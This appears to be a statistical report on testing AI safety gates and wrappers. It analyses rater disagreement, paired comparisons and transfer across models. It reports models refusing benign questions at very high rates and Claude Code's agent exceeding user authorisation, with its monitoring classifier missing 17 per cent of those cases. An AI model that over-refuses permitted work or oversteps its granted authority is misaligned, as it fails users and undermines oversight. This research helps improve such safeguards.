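Scoring by the share of raters has drawbacks too. No system can score more than 0.5 on this item, so totals look low even for a system that always makes the best choice. The score also measures popularity and ignores costs. Three in ten staff would cancel the video plan, but the company may still prefer that the system ask a question if a wrong cancellation costs 20 times as much as asking.

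An evaluator could use the acceptable set as the main score, fix its cut-off before the test, and report the share of raters next to it. If the gate helps by one score but not the other, the conclusion depends on how one treats minority opinions, and readers need to know that.

### Labels in existing datasets

EvaluatorDPT shows the convenience and the limits of single labels. Chandrasekaran took most of the data from existing collections of sentence pairs, in which people had judged whether one sentence follows from another. The label is YES if it follows, NO if it contradicts the other sentence, and TBD if it does neither. For example, "The manager approved one new project this quarter" does not establish that the manager approved all the new projects, so the label is TBD.

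The classifier was 82.6 per cent accurate on 44,597 test pairs, with F1 scores of 0.83 for YES, 0.85 for NO and 0.80 for TBD. Chandrasekaran relied on the rater agreement reported for the source datasets and did not run a new agreement study. The TBD pairs mainly represent missing evidence, and most readers would probably agree that the example above should be deferred. The scores are therefore little evidence of how well the classifier handles rules that people dispute.

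Some of the "errors" look defensible. In one pair, the first sentence is "well maybe something will open up for you" and the second is "maybe there will be an opening for you in the company". The classifier answered YES with a probability of 0.56, but the label is TBD because the first sentence states only a possibility. The second sentence also states only a possibility, so a reasonable rater could accept that it follows from the first. Scoring against a set of acceptable answers might count either answer as right.

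Chandrasekaran also compares the classifier with a version that can only answer YES or NO, whose average F1 score is 0.49. Much of that drop is unavoidable because the average includes the TBD class, on which this version must score zero. The comparison doesn't measure what the classifier would add as a gate in front of another model.

A reference answer supplied by a program can mislead in a similar way. Park and colleagues compared their agent's preferred action with that of a built-in planning program at 178 points in a simulated grid world. The two disagreed in 17.8 per cent of cases in the quarter with the lowest gate scores and 45.5 per cent in the quarter with the highest. They warn that this disagreement is not an error rate. Two routes to the same object may be equally good, so the agent can disagree with the program and still be right. The increase suggests that the gate score carries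 some information, but it does not show how many errors the gate would catch.

When several people have labelled each item, an evaluator can at least check how much the result depends on disputed labels. Tzouvaras, Skianis and Voulodimos (2026), in *CSE-UOI at SemEval-2026 Task 6*, built a system that classifies politicians' interview answers as clear replies, ambivalent answers or clear non-replies. It misclassified 11.2 per cent of the answers on which all raters agreed and 32.9 per cent of those on which only a majority agreed. Disputed answers may be harder to classify, or their labels may be less reliable, and these two error rates aren't enough to tell which.

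Older datasets offer alternatives to the single label. AmbigQA, from 2020, collects the plausible answers to an ambiguous question and pairs each with a reworded question that has only that answer, so it provides a set of acceptable answers and something close to clear twins of the original question. DICES, from 2023, keeps the individual safety ratings that dozens of people gave to each chatbot conversation, so a test can score by the distribution of judgements.

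AbstentionBench (2025) combines 20 datasets of questions that a model should sometimes decline to answer. Some lack context, rest on a false premise or have no known answer. AbstentionBench found that extra training in step-by-step reasoning made models worse at abstaining, by 24 per cent on average. The results on questions with missing context are more relevant to testing a gate on ambiguity than the overall score, because a question with no known answer may be clear.

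### Holds on ambiguous inputs and on their clear twins

Comparing ambiguous inputs with their clear twins tests whether a gate responds specifically to ambiguity. If it does, it should hold often on the ambiguous inputs and rarely on the twins. Suppose two gates each receive 100 ambiguous requests, on which raters agree that the system should hold, and their 100 clear twins. Without a gate, the model acts on every request, and acts correctly on all the twins.

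| | Gate A | Gate B |
|---|---|---|
| Holds on ambiguous requests | 60% | 60% |
| Holds on clear twins | 10% | 55% |
| Difference | 50 points | 5 points |
| Right decisions out of 200 | 150 | 105 |
| Right decisions by a matched-rate random gate | 100 | 100 |

On the ambiguous requests alone, the gates look identical. The twins reveal that Gate A distinguishes the two groups, while Gate B mostly just holds often. Gate B's 5-point difference could easily be chance. If it held only the ambiguous version in 20 pairs and only the twin in 15, McNemar's formula gives only 0.7, against the 3.84 needed for significance. (The number of items a test needs is a separate question.)

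The model may also hold back without the gate, so the evaluator has to subtract the model's contribution. Suppose the model alone holds back on 30 per cent of the ambiguous requests and 5 per cent of the twins, and the gated system holds back on 60 and 10 per cent. The gate then adds 30 percentage points on the ambiguous requests and 5 on the twins, so it accounts for 25 of the 50 points of difference between the two sets.

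The test works only on ambiguous inputs that the gate should hold. If raters think the system should answer the most likely reading, as with a question about the weather in Paris, a good gate should pass both the ambiguous input and its twin.

Published counts allow a rougher version of the test for two of the systems above. EvaluatorDPT chose TBD for 80 per cent of the TBD pairs and 9 per cent of the rest, which is strong discrimination on data of this kind. But the pairs are not twins, so differences in wording or subject may have helped it separate them.

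The gate that Tzouvaras and colleagues built adjusts a vote between two models, Gemini and Grok. It changes Gemini's vote to "ambivalent" when Gemini's responses are longer than the shortest quarter of the batch and Grok's five attempts don't all agree. On the development data, the published figures imply that the gate fired on 39 per cent of ambivalent answers and 19 per cent of clear ones. On the evaluation data, it fired on 49 per cent of ambivalent answers and 11 per cent of clear ones. Even in a batch with no ambivalent answers, about three-quarters of responses would meet the length condition, so the gate would depend almost entirely on the check on Grok's consistency to avoid false alarms.

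Tzouvaras and colleagues also scored the vote without the gate, so we can measure what the gate makes worse. On the development data, the gated system classified 20 more ambivalent answers correctly but 13 fewer clear ones. On the evaluation data, it classified 14 more ambivalent answers correctly but 6 fewer clear ones. McNemar's test statistic is at most 1.5 for the development data and 3.2 for the evaluation data, so neither net gain is statistically significant by itself.

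The study by Ozturk Birim and colleagues can't support this kind of test, although it has clear versions of every task. In the detection stage, four models had to name exactly three of the four types of ambiguity, and every task contained exactly three. If a model picked three types at random, 75 per cent of its picks would be right on average. The models scored between 83 and 96 per cent, which is only 8 to 21 points above chance. The study didn't ask them to look for ambiguity in the clear tasks, so the rate of false alarms is unknown.

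The studies also differ in whether they compared a gate with no gate:

| Work | How the items were classified | What the researchers compared |
|---|---|---|
| Tzouvaras and colleagues | Several raters per answer | A two-model vote with and without a gate |
| *Knowing When Not to Answer* | Details known to be missing from a script | A plain model, a gate, a random gate and a gate with true labels |
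| Park and colleagues | The model's own uncertainty | Agents with gated, constant and no critique |
| Chandrasekaran | One label per sentence pair | Versions of a classifier, with no separate model behind it |
| Ozturk Birim and colleagues | Planted ambiguities, checked by experts | Models on ambiguous and clear versions |
| *AgentAbstain* | Paired tasks | Agents on both versions |
| AbstentionBench, AmbigQA, XSTest | Labels or sets of answers | Models only |
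| DICES | Many ratings per conversation | Raters' judgements, with no gate |

Park and colleagues tested agents on 134 household tasks, with the same continued training in each arm. The agents succeeded 30.2 per cent of the time without critique, 74.2 per cent with constant critique and 78.3 per cent with the gate. The gate gained only five or six tasks over constant critique, but used about a sixth as many tokens. The result shows that selective critique helps an uncertain model, though the critic proposes a new action, so this is a revision loop rather than a holding gate. Testing whether the gate would recognise an ambiguous instruction would require pairing each ambiguous task with a clear version.

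## Repeating the comparison across runs, items and models

In the example with 200 cancellation requests, one model answered each request once, and the gate added 34 correct decisions. An evaluator can repeat the comparison with the same model and requests to see how much of that gain came from one lucky set of sampled answers. Repeating it with new requests of the same kind shows whether the gate works on wordings and accounts outside the original set. Repeating it with a different model shows whether the gain depended on the first model's particular mistakes.

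A company that has settled on one model may not need to test a second until it upgrades. It always needs new items, because its customers' requests will differ from the ones in the test. New runs are the easiest of the three to add, but repeating a run on the same item doesn't count as testing a new one.

### Ten runs of twenty items

Suppose an evaluator runs both arms ten times on each of 20 requests, which gives 200 pairs of decisions. On 8 requests the gate turns a wrong decision into a right one in every run, on 2 it does the reverse, and on the other 10 it changes nothing. The pairs then contain 80 improvements and 20 losses, a net gain of 30 percentage points. McNemar's statistic is 36, which looks highly significant, but the ten runs of each request only repeat one result. Counted by request, the split is 8 to 2, and ten tosses of a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven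 11 per cent of the time.

Real runs vary, so repeated runs usually add some information. If an evaluator runs n items K times each, the nK pairs are worth about nK / (1 + (K − 1)ρ) independent pairs, where ρ is the share of the variation in the paired differences that lies between items rather than between runs of the same item. In the example ρ is 1, so 200 pairs are worth 20. If ρ were 0.5, they would be worth about 36.

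The usual remedy is a clustered standard error, a technique from the social sciences that Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends for language models. For paired differences, it is

SE = √( Σ_c ( Σ_i (d_ic − d̄) )² ) / N

where d_ic is the difference for pair i in cluster c, and d̄ is the average over all N pairs. The formula adds up the deviations within each cluster before squaring them. Deviations in the same direction therefore reinforce each other, and a cluster whose members all agree counts as a single observation. In the example, treating the 200 pairs as independent gives a standard error of 4.5 points, and clustering by request gives 14.3.

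A cluster can be any group of items that are likely to succeed or fail together, such as four wordings of one situation or an ambiguous request and its clear twin. The correction can be large. Miller computed both kinds of standard error for Anthropic models on three public tests. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text, the clustered error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. On MGSM, which repeats the same mathematics problems in several languages, the ratio was 1.88, and on RACE-H, another reading test, it was only 1.10. (*evalci* (2026), which describes a software tool for these calculations, attributes the threefold figure to repeated sampling of the same item, but it comes from questions that share a passage.)

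Clustering does not make up for having too few requests. In the example, the clustered 95 per cent interval runs from about 2 to 58 points, which excludes zero, but the coin-toss calculation gives 11 per cent. The results differ because the interval relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many observations follow a bell curve, and the example has only 20 requests. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against such intervals for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. One of its real examples is a tool-use test with 20 questions.

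Extra runs still help up to a point. Miller gives a formula for the smallest difference between two arms that a test will usually detect (80 per cent of the time, at the 5 per cent significance level):

δ = 2.8 × √( (ω² + σ_A²/K + σ_B²/K) / n )

ω² is the variance between items in the true difference between the arms, and σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances between runs in each arm. Only these last two shrink as K grows. In Miller's example, with ω² = 1/9 and both σ² = 1/6, 198 items run once can reveal a difference of 13.2 points. Ten runs of each item bring that down to 7.5 points, and no number of runs could bring it below 6.6. Using ten times as many items, each run once, would require the same number of model answers and bring it down to 4.2. The formula assumes fresh runs in both arms. With replay, there is usually less noise to average out.

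Miller advises against using greedy decoding to remove the noise between runs, even though it needs fewer runs. Suppose a model answers true-or-false questions, and its probability of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. The variance between questions is then 1/12. Greedy decoding rounds each probability to 0 or 1, which triples the variance to 1/4. The evaluator has removed noise that extra runs could have averaged out, but has increased the noise that only more items can reduce. On ambiguous inputs, greedy decoding also makes a model that would cancel the video plan 60 per cent of the time cancel it every time, so the evaluator never tests the gate on the other 40 per cent of actions.

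### Items and models as samples

A standard error over items makes sense only if the items represent a larger population, such as all the ambiguous requests that customers might send. Psychologists have argued over the same problem since at least 1973, when Clark warned about it. A typical experiment shows many participants the same few words or photographs. If the analysis treats those stimuli as fixed, its conclusion extends to new participants but not to new stimuli. Judd, Westfall and Kenny repeated the warning in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012), and Chang and Lane remark in *Generalizing across stimuli as well as subjects* that the problem has received surprisingly little attention given how long it has been known.

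In a test of a gate, the models take the place of the participants and the requests take the place of the photographs. An evaluator who tests ten models on 20 requests may learn a lot about those 20 requests and little about the next one. To treat both as samples, the evaluator allows for three sources of variation in the gate's gain. With m models and n items, the variance of the average gain is roughly

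σ_M²/m + σ_I²/n + σ_MI²/(mn)

where σ_M measures how much the gain varies between models, σ_I how much it varies between items, and σ_MI how much particular models differ on particular items. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, review designs of this sort.

Suppose σ_M is 8 percentage points, σ_I is 50 and σ_MI is 40. With 4 models and 200 items, the standard error of the average gain is 5.5 points. Raising the number of items to 2,000 reduces it to 4.2, and adding more items can't bring it below 4. Testing 10 models on the original 200 items reduces it to 4.4, so adding six models reduces the error almost as much as adding 1,800 items.

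Evaluators usually pick models because they are popular, cheap or already installed, not at random, and the available models change within months. A standard error over models may therefore describe a population that hardly exists. This gives a company choosing between three models good reason to treat them as fixed and draw conclusions about those three. But a supplier who says that a gate works with any model still needs to estimate how much the gain varies across models, because the claim extends beyond the models tested.

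Models from one vendor also provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated models. They often share training data and safety training, so they are likely to make the same mistakes and respond to a gate in the same way. Four models from one company therefore form a cluster, much like four wordings of one request. The evaluator can group the results by vendor, but a typical study covers so few vendors that this will produce a very wide interval.

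### One wrapper on ten models

Kereopa-Yorke, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *The Harness Is the Contract*, a Flinders University study, put one wrapper around ten models. They argue that a regulator buying an AI system should specify and audit the wrapper and treat the model as a replaceable part, which requires the wrapper to work on many models. According to the method section, four of the models came from OpenAI, two each from Anthropic and Microsoft, and one each from Meta and Mistral. (The abstract lists Google in place of Mistral.)

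The test had 146 questions about regulated services in South Australia, such as court procedure, adult safeguarding and bushfire preparation. Sixteen questions were labelled for refusal and 14 for escalation to a person. Another 56 were low-risk questions that a system should not refuse. Claude Opus 4.7 drafted 64 of the questions, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were among the three models that screened them. The researchers acknowledge the circularity of testing these three models on questions they helped to produce.

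Each model answered every question once, at temperature zero, under four conditions. In the first, it had only the question and a general prompt. In the second and third, it also had passages from a collection of government sources, found by a simple search method in one and a stronger method in the other. In the fourth, the wrapper inserted policy rules into the prompt, supplied passages from a register of 951 approved sources, and required the answer to include a form with fields for refusal, escalation and citations. Software read the form and flagged answers that didn't follow it, but didn't block them or request new ones. In this report's terms, this is a prompt-rewriting wrapper without a holding gate.

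The main results are how often the models refused and how much they agreed. Agreement is the average Jaccard similarity over all 45 pairs of models, where a pair's similarity is the number of questions both models refused divided by the number at least one refused.

| Condition | Lowest refusal rate | Highest refusal rate | Range | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 1.37% | 97.26% | 95.89 points | 0.186 |
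| Simple search | 2.05% | 39.73% | 37.68 points | 0.130 |
| Stronger search | 2.05% | 36.99% | 34.94 points | 0.138 |
| Wrapper | 6.85% | 28.77% | 21.92 points | 0.326 |

The wrapper narrowed the range of refusal rates across models by a factor of 4.37. A range depends only on the two most extreme models, and Claude Opus 4.7 accounted for much of this one by refusing 142 of the 146 questions without the wrapper. When Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues excluded that model, the factor fell to 2.66, still substantial. But a narrower range doesn't mean better decisions, since a wrapper that made every model refuse a random tenth of the questions would shrink the range almost to zero.

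The refusal F1 score measures whether the models refused the right questions, the 16 labeled as ones to refuse. It rose for all ten models. The published scores and refusal rates together imply the following counts.

| Model | Refused of the 16, alone | With wrapper | Refused of the other 130, alone | With wrapper | F1, alone and with wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 | 16 | 126 | 8 | 0.20, 0.80 |
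| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 13 | 74 | 29 | 0.25, 0.45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 15 | 5 | 15 | 0.00, 0.65 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0 | 7 | 2 | 3 | 0.00, 0.54 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10 | 13 | 29 | 1 | 0.36, 0.87 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 15 | 15 | 42 | 14 | 0.41, 0.67 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6 | 14 | 8 | 9 | 0.40, 0.72 |
| Phi-4 | 13 | 10 | 22 | 12 | 0.51, 0.53 |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 8 | 5 | 51 | 19 | 0.21, 0.25 |
| Ministral 3B | 5 | 7 | 11 | 3 | 0.31, 0.54 |

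The same rise in F1 can come from quite different changes in refusals. Opus, Sonnet and GPT-4.1-nano refused the same number of the 16 questions with the wrapper as without it, so their whole gain came from refusing fewer of the other questions. GPT-5.5 went from refusing none of the 16 to refusing 15. The two Phi models from Microsoft refused three fewer of the 16 with the wrapper, and their scores rose only because they cut other refusals by more. The researchers write that the wrapper harmed no model, but a regulator concerned mainly with missed refusals would disagree about the two Phi models.

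All ten scores moved in the same direction. If the wrapper did nothing and the models were independent, this would happen about twice in 1,000 tests. If models from the same vendor always moved together, only the five vendors would count, and it would happen about 6 times in 100. The true figure is probably between the two. The ten scores also depend on the same 16 questions, so a few odd labels could affect all of them. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues consider their results on the range and on agreement more robust because those results draw on 5,840 responses, but the responses come from 146 questions and ten models, with no repeated runs.

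Their data give some evidence of how similar models from one vendor are. When the models ran alone, the most similar pairs were Opus and Sonnet, at 0.601, and GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4.1-nano, at 0.500. The researchers attributed both results to a shared vendor. For the Anthropic pair, however, the refusal rates explain nearly all of the similarity. Opus refused 142 questions and Sonnet 87, so both would have refused about 85 of the same questions by chance, and the published similarity implies 86. The OpenAI pair is much better evidence of a vendor effect. Those models refused 39 and 57 questions, which would give an overlap of about 15 by chance, but they shared 32.

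The wrapper also changed the form of the answers more evenly across models than their quality. The share of responses with a citation rose from 0.55 per cent for the models alone to about 60 per cent with either search method and 77 per cent with the wrapper. Llama 3.1 8B cited a source in 87 per cent of its responses, more than any other model. But an automatic check accepted on average only 7 per cent of the citations in those responses, compared with 59 per cent for Opus.

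In a separate test, four models received 30 hostile requests for items such as fake eviction notices. With the wrapper, the share of responses containing the requested fake fell from 13.45 to 3.36 per cent. The paper's introduction gives a fall from 23.3 to 3.3 per cent, but that result is for GPT-5.5 alone, and a recheck raised the 3.3 to 6.7. The wrapper did worse when the researchers planted false statements in six source documents. GPT-5.4-mini repeated two of the statements as fact, and Opus repeated none. After the researchers added an instruction to screen the sources, neither model repeated any, but a test with six documents is only a first indication.

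### Instructions that depended on the labels

For 43 of the 146 questions, the wrapper added instructions based on the benchmark's own labels. If the label called for a refusal, the prompt contained the line "Refuse unsafe requests and set REFUSAL: yes and REFUSAL INTENT: yes." Questions labelled for escalation got a similar line, and a high-risk label added more cautious language and a request for human review. This is the most direct kind of granted information. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues disclose it and explain that in use a separate classifier would supply these signals. The test leaves out the mistakes that classifier would make.

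To see how much the triggers mattered, they recalculated the results on the 103 questions without any. On these questions, the wrapper narrowed the range of refusal rates 5.16-fold, up from 4.37-fold, to 18.45 points. Agreement between models, however, was now lower with the wrapper (0.105) than without it (0.127), though still slightly higher than with the stronger search method (0.087).

The researchers attribute this reversal partly to the GPT-4.1 pair, whose similarity without the wrapper stayed at 0.500. But that one pair out of 45 can't explain it, because without it the average similarity would still be about 0.119 for the bare models and at most 0.107 for the wrapped ones. Their more convincing explanation is that much of the original agreement came from the 43 questions on which all ten models had received the same hint.

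The reversal removes the evidence that the wrapper makes models agree more than they would alone, but it doesn't show that the wrapper did damage. None of the 103 questions should be refused, so agreement here only measures whether models needlessly refuse the same ones.

The rise in F1 can't be tested on these questions, for the same reason. The researchers suggest a future benchmark in which some questions call for a refusal but the wrapper can't give the hint. A smaller experiment, rerunning the 43 questions with the triggers switched off, would take 430 model calls and show directly how many of the correct refusals remain.

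One reply to the suspicion that the labels produced the results is that the added lines concern only how to fill in the form, while the model still decides whether to refuse. But "Refuse unsafe requests" does more than explain how to fill in the form. Even a reminder purely about the form would reveal the answer if it appeared only on the questions that the model should refuse.

The F1 scores for escalation, between 0.42 and 0.57, are some evidence that the hints didn't determine the outcome, but they don't rule it out for every model. Models often ignored the hints. Eight of the ten escalated fewer than two-thirds of the 14 questions labelled for escalation, and Phi-4-mini-reasoning refused only 5 of the 16 it should have refused. But GPT-5.5 escalated 13 of the 14, and its F1 was low because it also escalated many other questions, which a hint on the right ones would not prevent. GPT-5.5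 also went from 0 to 15 correct refusals, and the hint may explain most of that increase.

The strongest reply is that the triggers can't explain the drop in needless refusals on the 56 low-risk questions, where no hint appeared. Opus's rate fell from 92.86 per cent without the wrapper to zero with it, Sonnet's from 53.57 to 8.93 per cent, and Phi-4-mini-reasoning's from 55.36 to 16.07 per cent.

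Even on the 103 questions, the wrapper still used the labels in another way. Each benchmark question comes with a list of its correct sources, and the wrapper used that list to decide which passages to put first. A deployed system would have no such list. Ordering the passages this way probably improved the citation results and may have made some models more likely to answer.

### Why needless refusals fell

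The wrapper's prompt always told the model to prefer bounded answers over refusal, and the bare model's prompt did not. The study has no condition that isolates this instruction, but it could explain a good part of the fall in needless refusals. If so, a company could get that benefit by adding one line to its existing prompt. A prompt-only control, in which the bare model gets the same line, would test this with little extra work.

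The two search conditions limit how much the sentence can explain. Their prompts excluded the wrapper's policy text, yet no model refused more than 39.73 per cent of the questions with the simple search method. Opus's refusal rate must therefore have fallen by at least 57 points once it had sources to read, compared with 81 points with the full wrapper. Perhaps it refused so often without sources because it could not confirm local details from memory.

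The measurement may also have contributed. With the wrapper, software read a refusal field that the model had filled in. Without the wrapper, the software searched the text for phrases such as "I cannot" and "not appropriate". Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues point out that this search counts an answer as a refusal if the model says it cannot find something and then answers anyway. The search also looks for the word "refuse" on its own, so it might count a helpful answer about a landlord who refuses to make repairs. The researchers expect their main results to hold if they use the same phrase search in all conditions, but they have not yet checked. They stored all the responses, so they could do this without running a model, and one person could read Opus's 52 supposed refusals of low-risk questions in an afternoon.

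### Moving a gate to another model

A gate that helps one model can make a more accurate one worse, even if the gate's own error rates stay the same, as an earlier example showed. Let p be the share of the model's actions that are wrong, d the share of wrong actions that the gate stops, and f the gate's false-hold rate. The gain in correct decisions per action is p × d − (1 − p) × f, which is positive only if p is greater than f / (d + f).

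The gate in the example with 200 requests has d = 70 per cent and f = 8.9 per cent, so it has no net effect on a model that is wrong about 11 per cent of the time. Per 100 actions, it adds about 23 correct decisions if the model gets 40 wrong and about 7 if it gets 20 wrong, but reduces the number of correct decisions by about 5 if it gets only 5 wrong. An evaluator who reports only the gain might conclude that the gate had failed to transfer to the model with 5 wrong actions, even though its ability to tell good actions from bad had not changed. Reporting d and f for each model alongside the gain avoids this. The Flinders results show the same effect on a small scale. GPT-5.4-mini refused none of the low-risk questions by itself, so the wrapper could only add needless refusals on those questions, and it added one.

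In practice d and f may change too, since a stronger model's remaining errors may be harder to spot. Kikuta (2026) tested this in *Edit Recommendation*. After a chatbot had written a piece of code or text, a model suggested five changes the user might ask for next, and a gate decided whether to show them. Kikuta trained the gate, a small language model, on 40,711 sets of suggestions from four models, then tested it on 1,136 later conversations with suggestions from those four models and four new ones.

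The measure was AUROC, the probability that the gate scores a randomly chosen good set of suggestions higher than a randomly chosen bad one. Random guessing scores 0.5. The trained gate averaged 0.690 on the models included in its training and 0.675 on new models, while the best ready-made decision model averaged 0.587 and 0.583, respectively. A smaller version of the gate dropped more on the new models, from 0.663 to 0.621.

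Two of the new models were OpenAI models with close relatives in the training set, which might have made the transfer easy. But the gate did slightly worse on those two, averaging 0.66, compared with 0.69 on the other two. Kikuta found that the gate tended to rank outputs better for models with lower success rates, and two of the new models had the lowest of all. This may have raised the new group's average relative to the old group's.

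The threshold may not transfer as well as the ranking. Kikuta set thresholds on conversations from late 2024 and tested them on conversations from 2025. For GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the new models, a threshold meant to show suggestions 20 per cent of the time showed them 28 per cent. Among the suggestions shown, the success rate rose from 47 to 62 per cent, but the gate withheld 63 per cent of the useful ones. The shift from 20 to 28 per cent could come from the new model or the later conversations. In either case, a company with a fixed limit on interruptions would have to adjust the threshold.

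A gate transfers unchanged if it works on a new model while keeping the same rules, training and threshold, and nobody has used the new model's outputs to adjust them. If the supplier resets the threshold for each model, the test shows only that the gate's ranking of outputs transfers. If the supplier retrains the gate or rewrites its rules each time, the test shows that the method can produce a working gate for each model. All three may be worth buying, but their costs to the customer differ. A gate that needs retuning requires labelled outputs from every new model, and it may work badly between an upgrade and the next round of labelling.

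The Flinders wrapper was the same for all ten models, so its results were achieved without retuning. By contrast, the questions from Sun's calendar layer failed on Llama 3 until Sun restricted them to the missing fields, so the layer achieved its perfect score only after retuning. Testing the repaired layer on a third model would show whether the repair transfers.

Results across models are often mixed. Tang and Lin's written rule, for example, had a significant benefit for only one of seven models when the prompts contained no filler. A significant gain on one model and a nonsignificant gain on another don't by themselves show that a gate works better on the first. Suppose a gate adds 8 percentage points on model A and 3 on model B, each with a standard error of 3. Only the gain on A is significant, which leaves open whether the gate helps on B. The difference between the gains is 5 points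 with a standard error of about 4.2, so the evaluator can't say that the gate works better on A.

If model C also loses 6 points with the gate, the difference from A is 14 points, more than three standard errors. The effect then varies between models, and the average gain of under 2 points doesn't describe any of the three. The evaluator can recommend the gate for A and advise against it for C. To predict its effect on a fourth model, they need an explanation of the variation, such as the models' error rates without the gate. An explanation chosen after seeing three results will nearly always fit them, so the better test is to measure the next model's error rate without the gate, write down the predicted gain, and only then run the gated arm.

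## What a controlled test leaves open about real use

The 200 cancellation requests were deliberately hard, and 40 per cent of the model's actions on them were wrong. In real use, most requests are clear and errors are much rarer. Customers, attackers, staff and later versions of the model may also change their behaviour once a gate is in place.

### When errors are rare

Suppose the gate stops 70 per cent of wrong outputs and holds 9 per cent of good ones, roughly as in the test. The table shows what it does to 10,000 outputs as errors become rarer.

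| Outputs that are wrong | Errors stopped | Errors missed | Good outputs held | Share of holds that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2,800 | 1,200 | 540 | 84% |
| 9% | 630 | 270 | 819 | 43% |
| 1% | 70 | 30 | 891 | 7% |

In the last row, staff who reviewed the holds would find nothing wrong with about 13 in every 14. Catching more errors would hardly help, since even a gate that stopped all 100 would be right on only 10 per cent of its holds. To be right on half of them, the gate would have to cut its false-hold rate from 9 to 0.7 per cent. A test with 200 good inputs can't measure a rate that low, because it would produce only one or two false holds. (Whether 891 false holds are too many for 70 stopped errors depends on the break-even cost.)

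### Measuring a gate on live traffic

In shadow mode, the gate runs on live traffic and records its verdicts, but the software ignores them and sends every output as before. The operator learns how often the gate would hold an output and how long each check takes, and can have people label the outputs it would have held to find out how many of those holds are false. Like any replay, shadow mode can't show what would have happened after a hold, such as whether the customer would have answered a clarifying question or left.

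An operator can fill this gap by applying the gate to a random share of customers and comparing them with the rest on an outcome visible in both groups, such as cancellations that customers later reverse. Assigning whole customers is better than assigning single requests, because someone who gets a clarifying question may word the next request differently. If each customer sends one request and the gate cuts wrong actions from 1 to 0.3 per cent, the operator needs about 2,100 customers in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. If both error rates are a tenth as high, it needs about 21,000 in each group. The design cannot be used where errors cause serious harm, because the ungated group remains exposed to them.

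An operator that already runs the gate for everyone can audit its verdicts, but the auditor needs to review a random sample of the passed outputs as well as the holds. Many would start with the holds, because these generate complaints and staff have to handle them. A review of holds alone would find the same 70 right and 891 wrong verdicts in the last row whether the gate had missed 30 errors or 3,000.

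If an auditor checks a random sample of n passed outputs and finds no errors, they can be 95 per cent confident that the error rate among passes is below about 3/n. With 600 outputs checked, that limit is about 0.5 per cent. This "rule of three" follows from the probability that the sample contains no errors, which is (1 − p)ⁿ if a share p of the passed outputs is wrong. That probability falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n.

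Even within that limit, the gate could miss a large share of errors. With 1 per cent of outputs wrong, the gate passes 9,039 outputs in the example. An error rate of 0.5 per cent among them would mean 45 missed errors in addition to the 70 it stopped, so a gate that misses 39 per cent of errors could still produce a clean audit of 600 outputs. The rule also assumes that auditors recognise every error they see. If they notice only half, the limit doubles to 1 per cent.

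### Refusals and computing cost at Anthropic

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two classifiers that Anthropic trained to screen prompts and answers for information about chemical weapons. The researchers ran 5,000 randomly sampled Claude.ai conversations with and without the classifiers, which raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. The researchers also estimated that the classifiers would increase computation by 23.7 per cent, based on token costs for sampled traffic and assuming an efficient implementation.

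Anthropic's summary of this work, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), says the rise in refusals was not statistically significant. But the published error bars cover each refusal rate separately and don't account for the pairing. If both arms used the same stored answers, a gate that only blocks could not have removed any refusals, so it would have caused all 19 extra ones.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tested a successor in shadow mode on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. A first stage that uses little computation reads the model's internal activations and sends suspicious exchanges, about 5.5 per cent of traffic, to a larger classifier. The system flagged 0.05 per cent of queries. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system adds about 1 per cent to computation and that its flag rate is 87 per cent lower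 than the original system's.

The 87 per cent drop depends on which earlier figure is the baseline. It compares the new flag rate with the 0.38 points measured on the 5,000 conversations, for classifiers with different rules in front of a different model. Cunningham and colleagues also list production refusal rates for the systems in their own study. Compared with the previous generation's 0.073 per cent, the drop is about 32 per cent, and two intermediate versions refused less than the final one (0.038 and 0.036 per cent). The saving in computation is much clearer, as the final system adds 3.5 per cent of what the previous generation added.

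Anthropic calls the 0.05 per cent a refusal rate on "harmless queries", whereas the paper defines it as the share of all queries refused. The difference hardly matters for ordinary users, since false holds can't exceed 0.05 per cent of queries either way. But neither document gives the share of flagged queries that were harmful, or the number of harmful exchanges the system let through.

The evidence on missed attacks comes from people Anthropic invited to break the system. They found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 against the previous generation. If the two systems were equally vulnerable, a result at least this favourable to the new one would occur about 15 per cent of the time.

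### The Claude Code classifier

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports the company's own tests of the classifier that approves or blocks its programming agent's actions. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, the classifier blocked 0.4 per cent of harmless actions. It missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases where the agent had exceeded the user's authorisation. With so few cases, the 95 per cent interval for the miss rate runs from about 9 to 30 per cent.

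The 52 cases also came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The set therefore leaves out overstepping that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a classifier to detect. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but interpreted the user's consent too broadly. For example, it treated a user's request to "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's history. Like the cancellation requests, these inputs are ambiguous, so the classifier's misses are concentrated where the right decision is least clear.

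In a later account, Anthropic compares real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded them and found serious harm that the user hadn't asked for in 6.3 per cent of sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent with the classifier. Users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in the work they did and the risks they took. Flagging could also distort the comparison. If the safety systems flag more harmless sessions when the classifier is on, the share with serious harm falls even if the classifier prevents no harm.

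The same account cites, as evidence that the classifier is useful, that about 10 per cent of sessions at one customer, the payroll company Gusto, included a block. False holds alone could produce that figure. If the false-hold rate is 0.4 per cent per action, a session with 26 harmless actions has a 10 per cent chance of at least one false hold.

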